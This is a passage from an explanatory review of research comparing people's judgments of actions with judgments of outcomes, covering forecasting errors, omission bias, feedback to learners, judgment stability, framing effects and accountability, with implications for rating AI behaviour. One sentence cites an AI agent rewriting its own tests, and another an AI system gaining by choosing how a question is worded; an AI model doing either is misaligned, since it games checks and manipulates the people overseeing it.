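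The researchers had to change some of the plans, which explains a small part of the fall. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one. Si and colleagues left out those six and still found a significantly larger fall for the AI's ideas.

The scores given after the ideas were tried are also human judgments. The AI's ideas lost more than a point for novelty, although trying an idea does not make it less original. The reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work once they saw the details. They may also have given lower novelty scores to ideas that had failed, which would be a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

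Experiments on behaviour allow a more objective test. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one sample, using the same objective measure for all of them. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) used this method to study gym attendance in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. According to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, they randomly assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to one of 53 programmes. The best one offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout and raised weekly visits by up to 27 percent.

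Collins reports in *What we learn when we test everything* that 24 of the 53 programmes had a statistically significant effect, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 visits to an average of 1.48 a week. Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people had all tried to predict the effects, but their predictions were unrelated to the results. They were also 9.1 times too optimistic, according to Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022).

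Inflating every forecast by the same proportion would not have changed which programme looked best, as with the two barrier designs. The lack of correlation is worse, because it made the forecasts no help in choosing between programmes.

However, the task was hard, because scientists had thought all 53 programmes worth trying and the differences between them were small. The same forecasters would probably have judged well between a reward for attending and a fine for attending. People may therefore judge actions well enough to reject foolish proposals even when they cannot rank the sensible ones.

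These failures do not automatically favour end-state judgments, because somebody still has to forecast the end state, perhaps an expert much like the ones in these studies. People avoid the forecasting error only if they wait for the results and judge those.

### The value given to the act itself

People can also judge an action without forecasting anything. Cushman (2013) explains how in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, starting with two well-known moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the trolley. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but only a small minority approve of pushing the person, even though one person dies to save five in both cases.

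Cushman proposes that people have two systems for assigning value. One assigns value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and selects actions by their expected results. The other assigns value directly to kinds of action, such as hitting. Both systems involve feeling and process information, so the distinction is not between emotion and reason.

The two systems correspond to two families of learning algorithm. A model-based algorithm stores a map of which actions lead to which situations and rewards, then searches the map for the best route. This is flexible, but the search becomes very expensive when there are many possible routes. A model-free algorithm has no map. It stores a value Q for each action in each situation, and after each attempt it moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

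new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

In Cushman's example, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the stored value rises to about 1.5, which implies a learning rate (α) of roughly 0.3. The algorithm also treats reaching a valuable action as a reward. In a maze, it first learns that the last step before the goal is good, then that the step before that is good, and so on back to the start. It ends up making good moves without storing where they lead.

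Animals sometimes behave the same way. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it no longer wants to eat. Under some conditions the rat still presses the lever, and under others it stops, which suggests that rats have both kinds of system.

Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform harmless imitations of violence, such as firing a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else perform the same actions or made similar movements that didn't imitate violence. If the thought of an injury had caused the reaction, people who watched should have reacted as strongly.

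In later studies, participants said how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, and if they saw a football player break a leg. They also judged other people's conduct in trolley-style dilemmas. Those who disliked the thought of doing the harmless stabbing were much more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How much participants disliked seeing the injury predicted their judgments weakly or not at all.

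This suggests a different reading of d(a), the value a judge gives to an act apart from its results. On Cushman's account, much of d(a) comes from the results of past acts. Someone who refuses to deceive a friend, without thinking about what would follow, may be drawing on many earlier lies that ended badly. Their verdict can then contain information they would have missed by trying to forecast this particular lie's effects. But the stored value does not change when the facts change, so people recoil from a knife they know is made of rubber.

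The systems also interact. People can acquire an aversion to an act by watching others or listening to advice, so they can disapprove strongly of things they have never tried. Cushman's account of how people acquire this disapproval does not show that it is mistaken. For example, a person may still think on reflection that it is wrong to use someone to stop a trolley.

### Omission bias

The clearest cases where people may misjudge an action are those where their feelings about it conflict with their own aims. People often judge harm caused by an action to be worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency known as omission bias.

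In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe a vaccination experiment they published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most participants gave answers well below 9. Those participants' answers averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

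A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 children in 10,000, leaving the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000. If the parents of a million children did this, about 400 more children would die. In the earlier notation, the parent gives vaccinating a negative value, d(a), equal in size to a 5 in 10,000 chance of the child's death.

Baron and Ritov call this a bias because it keeps people from achieving their own goals. The objection that killing really is worse than letting die is serious when an action would harm one stranger to save another. It is weaker here, because the parent who refuses increases the danger to the child they want to protect.

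The parent may instead be treating deaths from the vaccine as losses and deaths prevented as gains, and weighting losses twice as heavily. This explanation fits the average limit equally well, but the two explanations would give different limits at a higher flu risk. If the risk were 100 in 10,000, a fixed dislike of acting would put the limit at 95, and double weighting would put it at 50. Baron and Ritov report that the bias shrank sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. This suggests that people were counting the two kinds of death separately.

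Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that earlier studies had shown any general reluctance to vaccinate, and argued that the measures used could create a false impression of it. They questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. In their data, people's choices depended more on the regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Baron and Ritov replied with a review and new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*.

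Omission bias has held up better in moral judgments. In a story from a 1991 study, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Ten of the 33 original participants thought the player behaved worse when he recommended it, and none thought he behaved worse when he stayed silent.

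Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the study with 313 people. Each person read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare an action with its matching omission. They still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by about 0.46 standard deviations. But they also thought the people who acted had intended the harm more and had done more to cause it. Some of the difference may therefore be a sensible inference about the character of the person who acted, rather than a bias.

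*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 21 samples and finds an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results.

Evidence from parents' real decisions is consistent with this but less conclusive. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame for side effects. Neither correlation proves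 that the bias causes refusals, because parents who already distrust vaccines may give more cautious answers to hypothetical questions about them.

People can avoid this error when they judge end states. Almost everyone would correctly say that a town where 10 children in 10,000 die is worse than one where 6 do. The error could return if they learned that a vaccine had killed the six.

### What people mean when they rate a learner

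People who train a dog or a robot judge many small actions, one after another. Several experiments suggest that they don't mean these ratings as rewards to be added up.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an owner who wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuit to mean "that was correct", he will learn the route. But if he only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path forever, because the biscuits stop once he goes indoors.

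Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind by showing 39 participants 24 separate moves by cartoon dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Participants were asked to teach the dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six of the 39 gave responses that would let a dog gain points overall by walking in a loop. One loop went out along the path and back through the forbidden garden, and on average the dog would have gained 1.20 points each time around.

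Participants behaved similarly when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments, and when it offered only spoken ones. In further experiments, people trained a single dog over time or taught programs that learned from their feedback, and they still used rewards mainly as signals.

Participants rewarded and punished the dog in different ways. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded nearly any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Those 16 seem to have been rating where the dog ended up more than the move it made. A developer who collects ratings of actions may therefore receive some ratings of states without knowing it.

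MacGlashan and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that ratings also depend on how good the learner already is. Trainers often praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement, then criticise the same action once the learner can do better. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the evidence comes from people who gave feedback after watching learners that behaved well, averagely or badly.

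The advantage function describes this pattern:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as it usually does. V(s) is the total to expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose an action leads to a total of 4. Its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is +2 for a beginner who usually gets 2 and −2 for a skilled learner who usually gets 6. These ratings would contradict each other if a program treated them as facts about the action alone. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, a learning algorithm that interprets feedback as advantage, and used it to teach a robot several behaviours.

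A related idea explains how people choose between two clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fell less far short of the best available. To calculate regret, one compares each action with the best possible behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour. Writing V* and A* for value and advantage under the best behaviour,

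regret of a clip = −(sum of A* over its actions)

A* is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so regret is never negative. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip equals V* at its start, minus the rewards earned during it, minus V* at its end.

In a hypothetical example, two robots look for a treasure worth 10 points and lose 1 point for each step. The near robot starts one step from the treasure, moves one step farther away, then comes back and takes it. The far robot starts eight steps away and takes three steps straight towards the treasure before the clip ends.

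| | Near robot | Far robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start (V*) | 9 | 2 |
| Reward earned in the clip | 7 | −3 |
| Best possible total from the end (V*) | 0 | 5 |
| Regret | 9 − 7 − 0 = 2 | 2 − (−3) − 5 = 0 |

The near robot scores 10 points higher on summed reward, but the far robot does better on regret because it made no mistakes. The near robot wasted two steps and succeeded only because it started next to the treasure. Applying the formula that converts reward-model scores into odds to the difference in regret predicts that 88 percent of people will prefer the far robot, whereas the summed-reward model predicts that practically everyone will prefer the near one.

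Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), they point out that many developers still interpret preferences as if people were adding up rewards. Those developers may be fitting a measure of how good each decision was and mistaking it for a measure of how good the results were.

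The regret model relies on the best behaviour that is actually possible, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's proposal relies on the person's own estimate of what follows a clip. People can judge by regret only if they know roughly what the best move was, which is easy on a small grid but much harder when the learner is better at the task than the judge.

### When experience can replace a forecast

If people store values for actions, as Cushman suggests, their judgments should be most accurate for actions they have seen many times, in similar conditions, with quick results. Suppose Virginia Beach builds its barrier and an operator has to decide before each storm whether to close the gates. The results of closing vary from storm to storm, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An operator who goes by the average of n past closures will typically be off by about 20/√n points, which is 10 points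 after 4 closures and 2 after 100. An engineer whose forecasts are typically off by 5 points will do better than the operator for the first 16 closures and worse after that.

The operator's advantage depends on conditions staying the same. If heavier rain starts to flood the neighbourhood from inland while the gates are shut, the operator's experience of a hundred good closures becomes misleading. The engineer can revise the forecast as soon as someone reports the rainfall, but the operator's habit will change only after several bad results, much as the well-fed rat keeps pressing the lever.

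Years of practice do not improve people's judgement if they never learn the results. This may partly explain why experts did so badly at predicting research results and gym attendance. Reviewers rarely find out how a rejected idea would have turned out, and most people who design programmes to change behaviour never see their programmes tested against 52 others.

An action is harder to judge when its effects come through a long chain of events. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of each of ten links should be only about 35 percent sure of the whole chain, but can at least write the links down and let other people check them. Stored values can also come to reflect distant results, but in the simple algorithm that Cushman describes, value moves back from the result toward the early action only about one step on each run through the chain. That works for a rat that runs the same maze many times,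 but it doesn't help residents decide whether to build a barrier that the city will build only once and whose full effects will take thirty years to appear.

People may judge a new action by their feelings about whatever it most resembles. This often works for judging what AI systems do, because much of it has a familiar counterpart. A programmer does not need to predict the consequences to object to an AI agent that rewrites its own tests, because programmers already know what to think of a colleague who does that. But the same habit would have led expert Go players to reject AlphaGo's famous move.

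## Whether the same judgment comes back later or in other words

Suppose a resident of Virginia Beach opposes the storm barrier one Monday and supports it the next, having learned nothing in between. If there is a right answer, the resident was wrong at least once. If a tenth of residents switched like this, at least a twentieth of all the answers would be wrong. People can also give the same wrong answer twice, so retesting them shows only the minimum rate of error. Researchers have retested people's judgments of actions and of futures, but separately and with different tasks.

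### The same action a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave six dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all of them British. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing one death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". They judged the same acts again six to eight days later. The characters had new names the second time, which made the stories harder to recognise.

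The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.66 overall (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72) and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. About 49 percent of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14 percent of cases, people crossed the midpoint, going from favouring an act to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most were not small shifts around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma.

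To check whether some people had changed their minds for good reasons, the researchers questioned 241 of the participants a third time, after another week. Someone who has found a good reason should keep the new opinion, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only 16 percent said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 17 percent of the changed ratings. Most of the changes therefore look like noise.

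*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires of general moral statements and found similar stability on three measures. The comparison is useful because the dilemmas are hard by design, which might make them a poor guide to other moral judgments. Earlier studies of one of the questionnaires had found retest correlations between 0.46 and 0.82, depending on the study and the moral topic.

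People change their answers most often when a decision is close. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given details such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients kept reappearing. Nearly everyone agreed on three of the pairs, and people made their usual choice on these at least 99 percent of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, who made their usual choice 86 to 88 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

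Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On the divisive pairs, people took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. They also had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. Stability depended more on the gap between the two patients' scores, which the researchers inferred from each participant's choices. Under the formula that converts reward-model scores into odds, a person chooses the higher-scoring patient 86 percent of the time if the gap is 1.8, and 99 percent if it is 4.6.

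If the two patients really have almost equal claims, changing the answer does little harm. But the scores may be close because the person has not decided how to weigh a year of life against a year of waiting. In that case, one of the two answers could be a serious mistake.

In all these tasks, people are told what will happen. The dilemmas specify that the five will live, and the kidney descriptions list the years gained. The stability figures therefore measure how consistently people value outcomes and the act itself, but not how consistently they predict outcomes. A resident's confidence in the floodgates could also vary from week to week, which would make judgments of real proposals less stable than judgments of dilemmas.

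### The same described state weeks later

The best evidence on end-state judgments comes from health economists, who measure how good or bad people think it is to live with various health problems. In one of their methods, the time trade-off, a person imagines living for ten years in a described state of health, then says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is six years, the state scores 0.6. States the person considers worse than death get negative scores, down to −1. The description mentions no treatment and no decision that led to the state.

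Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, tested this method on 226 Indonesian adults. Each person valued ten health states, which differed in the severity of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The same interviewer repeated the questions an average of 20 days later. The group's average value did not change significantly for 82 of the 86 states in the study, although the second set of answers was 0.042 higher overall.

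Individuals' answers were less steady. In the thesis that contains the full study, Purba gives each state an intraclass correlation, which measures how well the two sets of answers agree. The correlations range from −0.16 to 0.81, but most states had only 16 to 50 respondents, so the extremes mean little. All 226 people valued the worst state, which combined extreme problems of all five kinds. Its correlation was 0.64, and 87 percent of people were consistent about whether it was better or worse than death. About 6 percent of all the answers in the study moved by at least one point, which is half the length of the scale.

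Ratings of life satisfaction are slightly more stable. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports on 3,938 Americans who answered twice, 27 days apart on average. Single questions about their present life had retest correlations of 0.67 to 0.74, and the average of their answers to five questions had a correlation of 0.79. But these people were judging their own lives, which they already knew, so judgments of a described future would probably be less stable. The same people rated where they expected to be in five years on a ladder from the worst life to the best, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.66. Their answers depended on what they predicted as well as how they valued it.

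### Why the figures do not rank the two judgments

The 0.66 for dilemmas and the 0.64 for the worst health state are close, but the task changes such figures by far more than 0.02. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, Bijlenga, Birnie and colleagues (2011) had 81 people judge descriptions of how a complicated pregnancy turned out for mother and child. Participants used three methods and repeated some of the judgments 3 to 16 days later. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.69 when they marked a scale from 0 to 100 and 0.46 when they used a time trade-off. When they chose the better of two outcomes, it was 0.25, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The two measures are not strictly equivalent, and the retest used only a handful of descriptions, but the differences are large.

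| What people judged | Study | Time between answers | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in six dilemmas | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 6–8 days | 1 to 7 | correlation 0.66 |
| Worst health state | Purba | 20 days on average | −1 to 1 | intraclass correlation 0.64 |
| Pregnancy outcomes, rated | Bijlenga and colleagues | 3–16 days | 0 to 100 | intraclass correlation 0.69 |
| Pregnancy outcomes, time trade-off | Bijlenga and colleagues | 3–16 days | 0 days to 10 years | intraclass correlation 0.46 |
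| Pregnancy outcomes, choice of two | Bijlenga and colleagues | 3–16 days | A or B | kappa 0.25 |
| Own present life | *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* | 27 days on average | several | correlation 0.67–0.74 |

The figures also depend on what the researchers correlate. In the simplest case,

r = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance of noise)

*Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between repeated answers to time trade-offs among 211 people. This can't be compared with the 0.66 for dilemmas, because the 0.79 comes from comparing one person's values for many health states, while the 0.66 comes from comparing different people's answers to the same question. The two methods can give different correlations even when the answers are equally noisy. Suppose the noise in people's answers about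 health states has a standard deviation of 0.3. If different people's true values for one state have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.50. If one person's true values for many states have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.74.

The fairest available comparison uses tasks in which people choose between two options. Purba and colleagues also had their respondents choose between pairs of health states, and 72.5 percent of the choices were the same the second time. The figures from Boerstler and colleagues imply that two answers from the same person to the same pair would match roughly 80 percent of the time on the divisive kidney pairs and about 98 percent of the time or more on the easy ones. This slightly favours choices between actions, but the kidney study had shorter gaps and gave people far more practice, and nobody matched the two sets of pairs for difficulty.

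No published experiment appears to have asked the same people to judge both a set of proposed actions and the states those actions would produce. Psychologists who study dilemmas ask about the act, and health economists deliberately leave it out. The existing evidence therefore gives no good reason to think either judgment is more stable.

### The same facts in other words

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or order when the facts stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the most famous example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to choose between two programmes against an imagined disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Under the first, 200 people would be saved. Under the second, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first. Another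 group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first.

Both groups chose between the same two actions and knew the odds. The wording changed how they valued the results by presenting them as gains or as losses. People also value results when they judge end states, so they might rate a town where 200 of 600 patients survived above one where 400 of 600 died. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring end-state judgments, even though it tested a choice between actions. Someone who followed a rule against gambling with lives would have given the same answer to both versions.

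Some psychologists doubt that the two versions state the same facts. *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact. Simmons and Nelson, however, found that the effect remained when they added the word "exactly". The "at least" reading may therefore explain only part of the effect.

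Training in ethics does not seem to make people's judgments less sensitive to wording or order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of the disease problem and several trolley cases. The wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley cases affected the philosophers as much as they affected the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case made no difference. Philosophers who reported expertise on these problems, or a settled opinion about them, did no better.

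Experiments that give each wording to a different group cannot show how many individuals would change their answer. In the disease problem, 72 percent chose the first programme in one version and 22 percent in the other, so at least 50 percent of people would change their answer with the wording. The figure could be as high as 94 percent if nobody would choose the first programme in both versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

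People taking such a test may notice that the two versions match and make their answers consistent. Some will change their answers for no reason, as 14 percent did in the dilemma study when only the characters' names had changed. Researchers have to subtract those changes before attributing the rest to the wording.

Question order can also affect judgments of states. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, answers about how happy people had felt the day before followed much the same pattern as answers about their lives as a whole. The happiness question came right after one about life satisfaction, which may have led some people to keep thinking about their whole lives.

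### Stated priorities and rewarded answers

People can also say they want one thing in general and then reward something else when they see examples. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this in a public dataset from late 2023. 1,396 people rated how important it was to them that an AI system's answers have each of seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

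The researchers first measured each quality from the text. To measure how factual an answer was, for example, they counted its numbers and capitalised words. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give higher ratings to answers that scored higher on these measures. But they did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. So people's stated priorities were related to their ratings, and much of the apparent inconsistency came from crude measures.

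Length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature, although the survey of priorities had not mentioned it. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation of added length. People also perceived longer answers as more factual. Longer answers may contain more facts, so this does not prove that people were fooled. People's specific requests were a better guide to how they valued length than their general priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones.

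Descriptions of the future often use general words such as "safe" or "prosperous", while proposals tend to include concrete details. If a resident praises a safe city but rejects a floodwall, the conflict may arise because one question was general and the other specific, rather than because one was about a future and the other about an action.

### What repetition can repair

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces noise. If each answer is the sum of a stable part and independent noise, averaging k answers divides the variance of the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then

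r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one answer. At r = 0.66, three answers give 1.98/2.32, or about 0.85, and ten give 0.95. The time trade-offs for pregnancy outcomes, at 0.46, would need seven answers to reach 0.85. With enough repetition, then, a difference in noise between action judgments and end-state judgments becomes a difference in cost.

The formula overestimates reliability if the errors are not independent. The five questions about life satisfaction had an average reliability of 0.69, so the formula predicts 0.92 for their average, but the observed figure was 0.79. The questions do not all measure the same thing, and people answered them in one sitting, so a bad mood could lower all five answers. Repeated questions therefore improve reliability more if people answer them on different days.

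Averaging also assumes that the person's real opinion stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the late answers are better. The choices alone do not show which happened, and an average would mix the early and late answers.

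Keswani and colleagues also trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. One type of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on answers pooled from all participants, the gap was only 5 points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict an answer a person gives more or less at random. But for the least stable people, predictions also usually got worse as more questions separated them from the training data, which suggests their way of deciding had shifted.

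Repeating a question does not remove a bias that is part of a person's stable answer. The judge in the earlier example who values a protected city at 130 instead of 100 will still average 130 after a hundred interviews. Asking many people helps if their biases differ, but not if they share one, such as scope insensitivity. Developers could use both wordings of the disease problem equally often, which would bring support for the first programme to about 47 percent. That would stop anyone, including an AI system, from gaining by choosing the wording, but it would not show which programme is better.

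## Being held to account for process or for outcome

Organisations often try to get more careful judgments by making people answer for them. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they expect to answer for how it turned out. Virginia Beach, for example, could require the barrier's engineers to explain every assumption in their plans, or it could tie their pay to how much the streets flood.

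Experiments on accountability vary whether judges expect to be questioned about their process or their outcomes. They do not compare judgments of actions with judgments of end states, but they bear on that comparison indirectly by showing how people work when someone else evaluates their methods or their results. An engineer judging the proposed barrier could be held to account for either. A resident rating a picture of the future city could also have to explain their reasoning, but outcome accountability would be hard to arrange because nobody can directly measure how good the city is.

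### Simple and complicated tasks

In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga describes how researchers usually set up these experiments. To create process accountability, they warn participants that they will have to explain their reasoning in writing or in an interview. To create outcome accountability, they ask participants to justify their results or evaluate the results without asking for an explanation.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability made people use more information, while outcome accountability added noise to their judgments. They compared outcome accountability to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit, which tells the batter what to achieve but not how. De Langhe reports in *Contingencies* that participants held accountable for process were also more consistent and better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right.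 But some of the extra information they used was irrelevant, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

Explaining one's reasoning may help only when the facts of a case combine in certain ways. Suppose people have to predict how popular a mobile phone will be from two cues, its colour and its purpose. The table gives the correct answers in two versions of the task.

| Phone | Popularity in an additive task | Popularity in an interacting task |
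|---|---|---|
| Plain, for business | 40 | 70 |
| Flashy, for business | 60 | 40 |
| Plain, for music | 50 | 40 |
| Flashy, for music | 70 | 70 |

In the additive task, a flashy colour always adds 20 points and a music player always adds 10. Someone who knows the first three answers can work out the fourth as 60 + 50 − 40 = 70. In the interacting task, a flashy colour adds 30 points to a music phone but subtracts 30 from a business phone. The same sum gives 40 + 40 − 70 = 10, which is 60 points too low. People who look for the separate effect of each cue will do well only in the additive task, while people who remember how popular similar phones were can do well in both.

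De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, compared the two kinds of accountability using pictures of phones for elderly customers. Participants predicted each phone's popularity from its colour, shape and number of buttons, then learned the correct answer. Process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability in additive tasks, but not when these cues interacted. The researchers concluded that process accountability helps people work out the effect of each cue but does not change how they use their memory of earlier cases.

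*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites this study as evidence that outcome accountability improves performance in interacting tasks. The original paper claims only that process accountability had no advantage in those tasks. Even that matters for large public projects, because their effects often interact, as when closed floodgates keep out the sea but trap heavy rain.

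Later experiments in Berlin and Basel did not show this benefit. In Berlin, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots, whose effects interacted. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. This group was no more or less accurate than the others and did not switch to a different strategy. In Basel, 110 people did a version in which the features' effects simply added up, where justification should have helped. It did not make them more accurate either, although they felt slightly less confident just after justifying a judgment.

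The Berlin and Basel experiments compared process accountability with no accountability, whereas de Langhe and colleagues compared it with outcome accountability. Both results could be right if outcome accountability makes people worse at additive tasks and process accountability has no effect on how well they do. But everyone in Berlin and Basel earned money for accurate answers, so even those who did not have to justify anything were partly accountable for outcomes. The process accountability may also have been too weak to have an effect, because people had to justify only a few judgments.

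### Forecasting over ten months

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers. A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, came closer to real work. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015, and its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They all received the same training, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened.

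The researchers randomly assigned participants to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score came from activities that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of participants' written explanations. The outcome score was the Brier score, which measures the distance between forecasts and events:

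Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − result)²

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is 1 for the answer that proves correct and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, their score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
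|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.28 corresponds to giving the correct answer a 63 percent chance, and 0.33 corresponds to 59 percent. Individual forecasters in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those accountable for outcomes did better on later ones, which suggests that they learned more from experience.

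Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge because it led people to write more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, the new forecast was more accurate 85 percent of the time. Process accountability led to more of these changes, but the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer was in.

Part of the outcome group's advantage may have come from better feedback. Its members received accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever questions closed. Process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but did not get their accuracy scores until the tournament ended. The tournament also tested only the prediction step. Forecasters did not have to judge whether an event such as a missile test would be good, and Brier scores cannot measure whether such a judgment is right.

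### Combining the results

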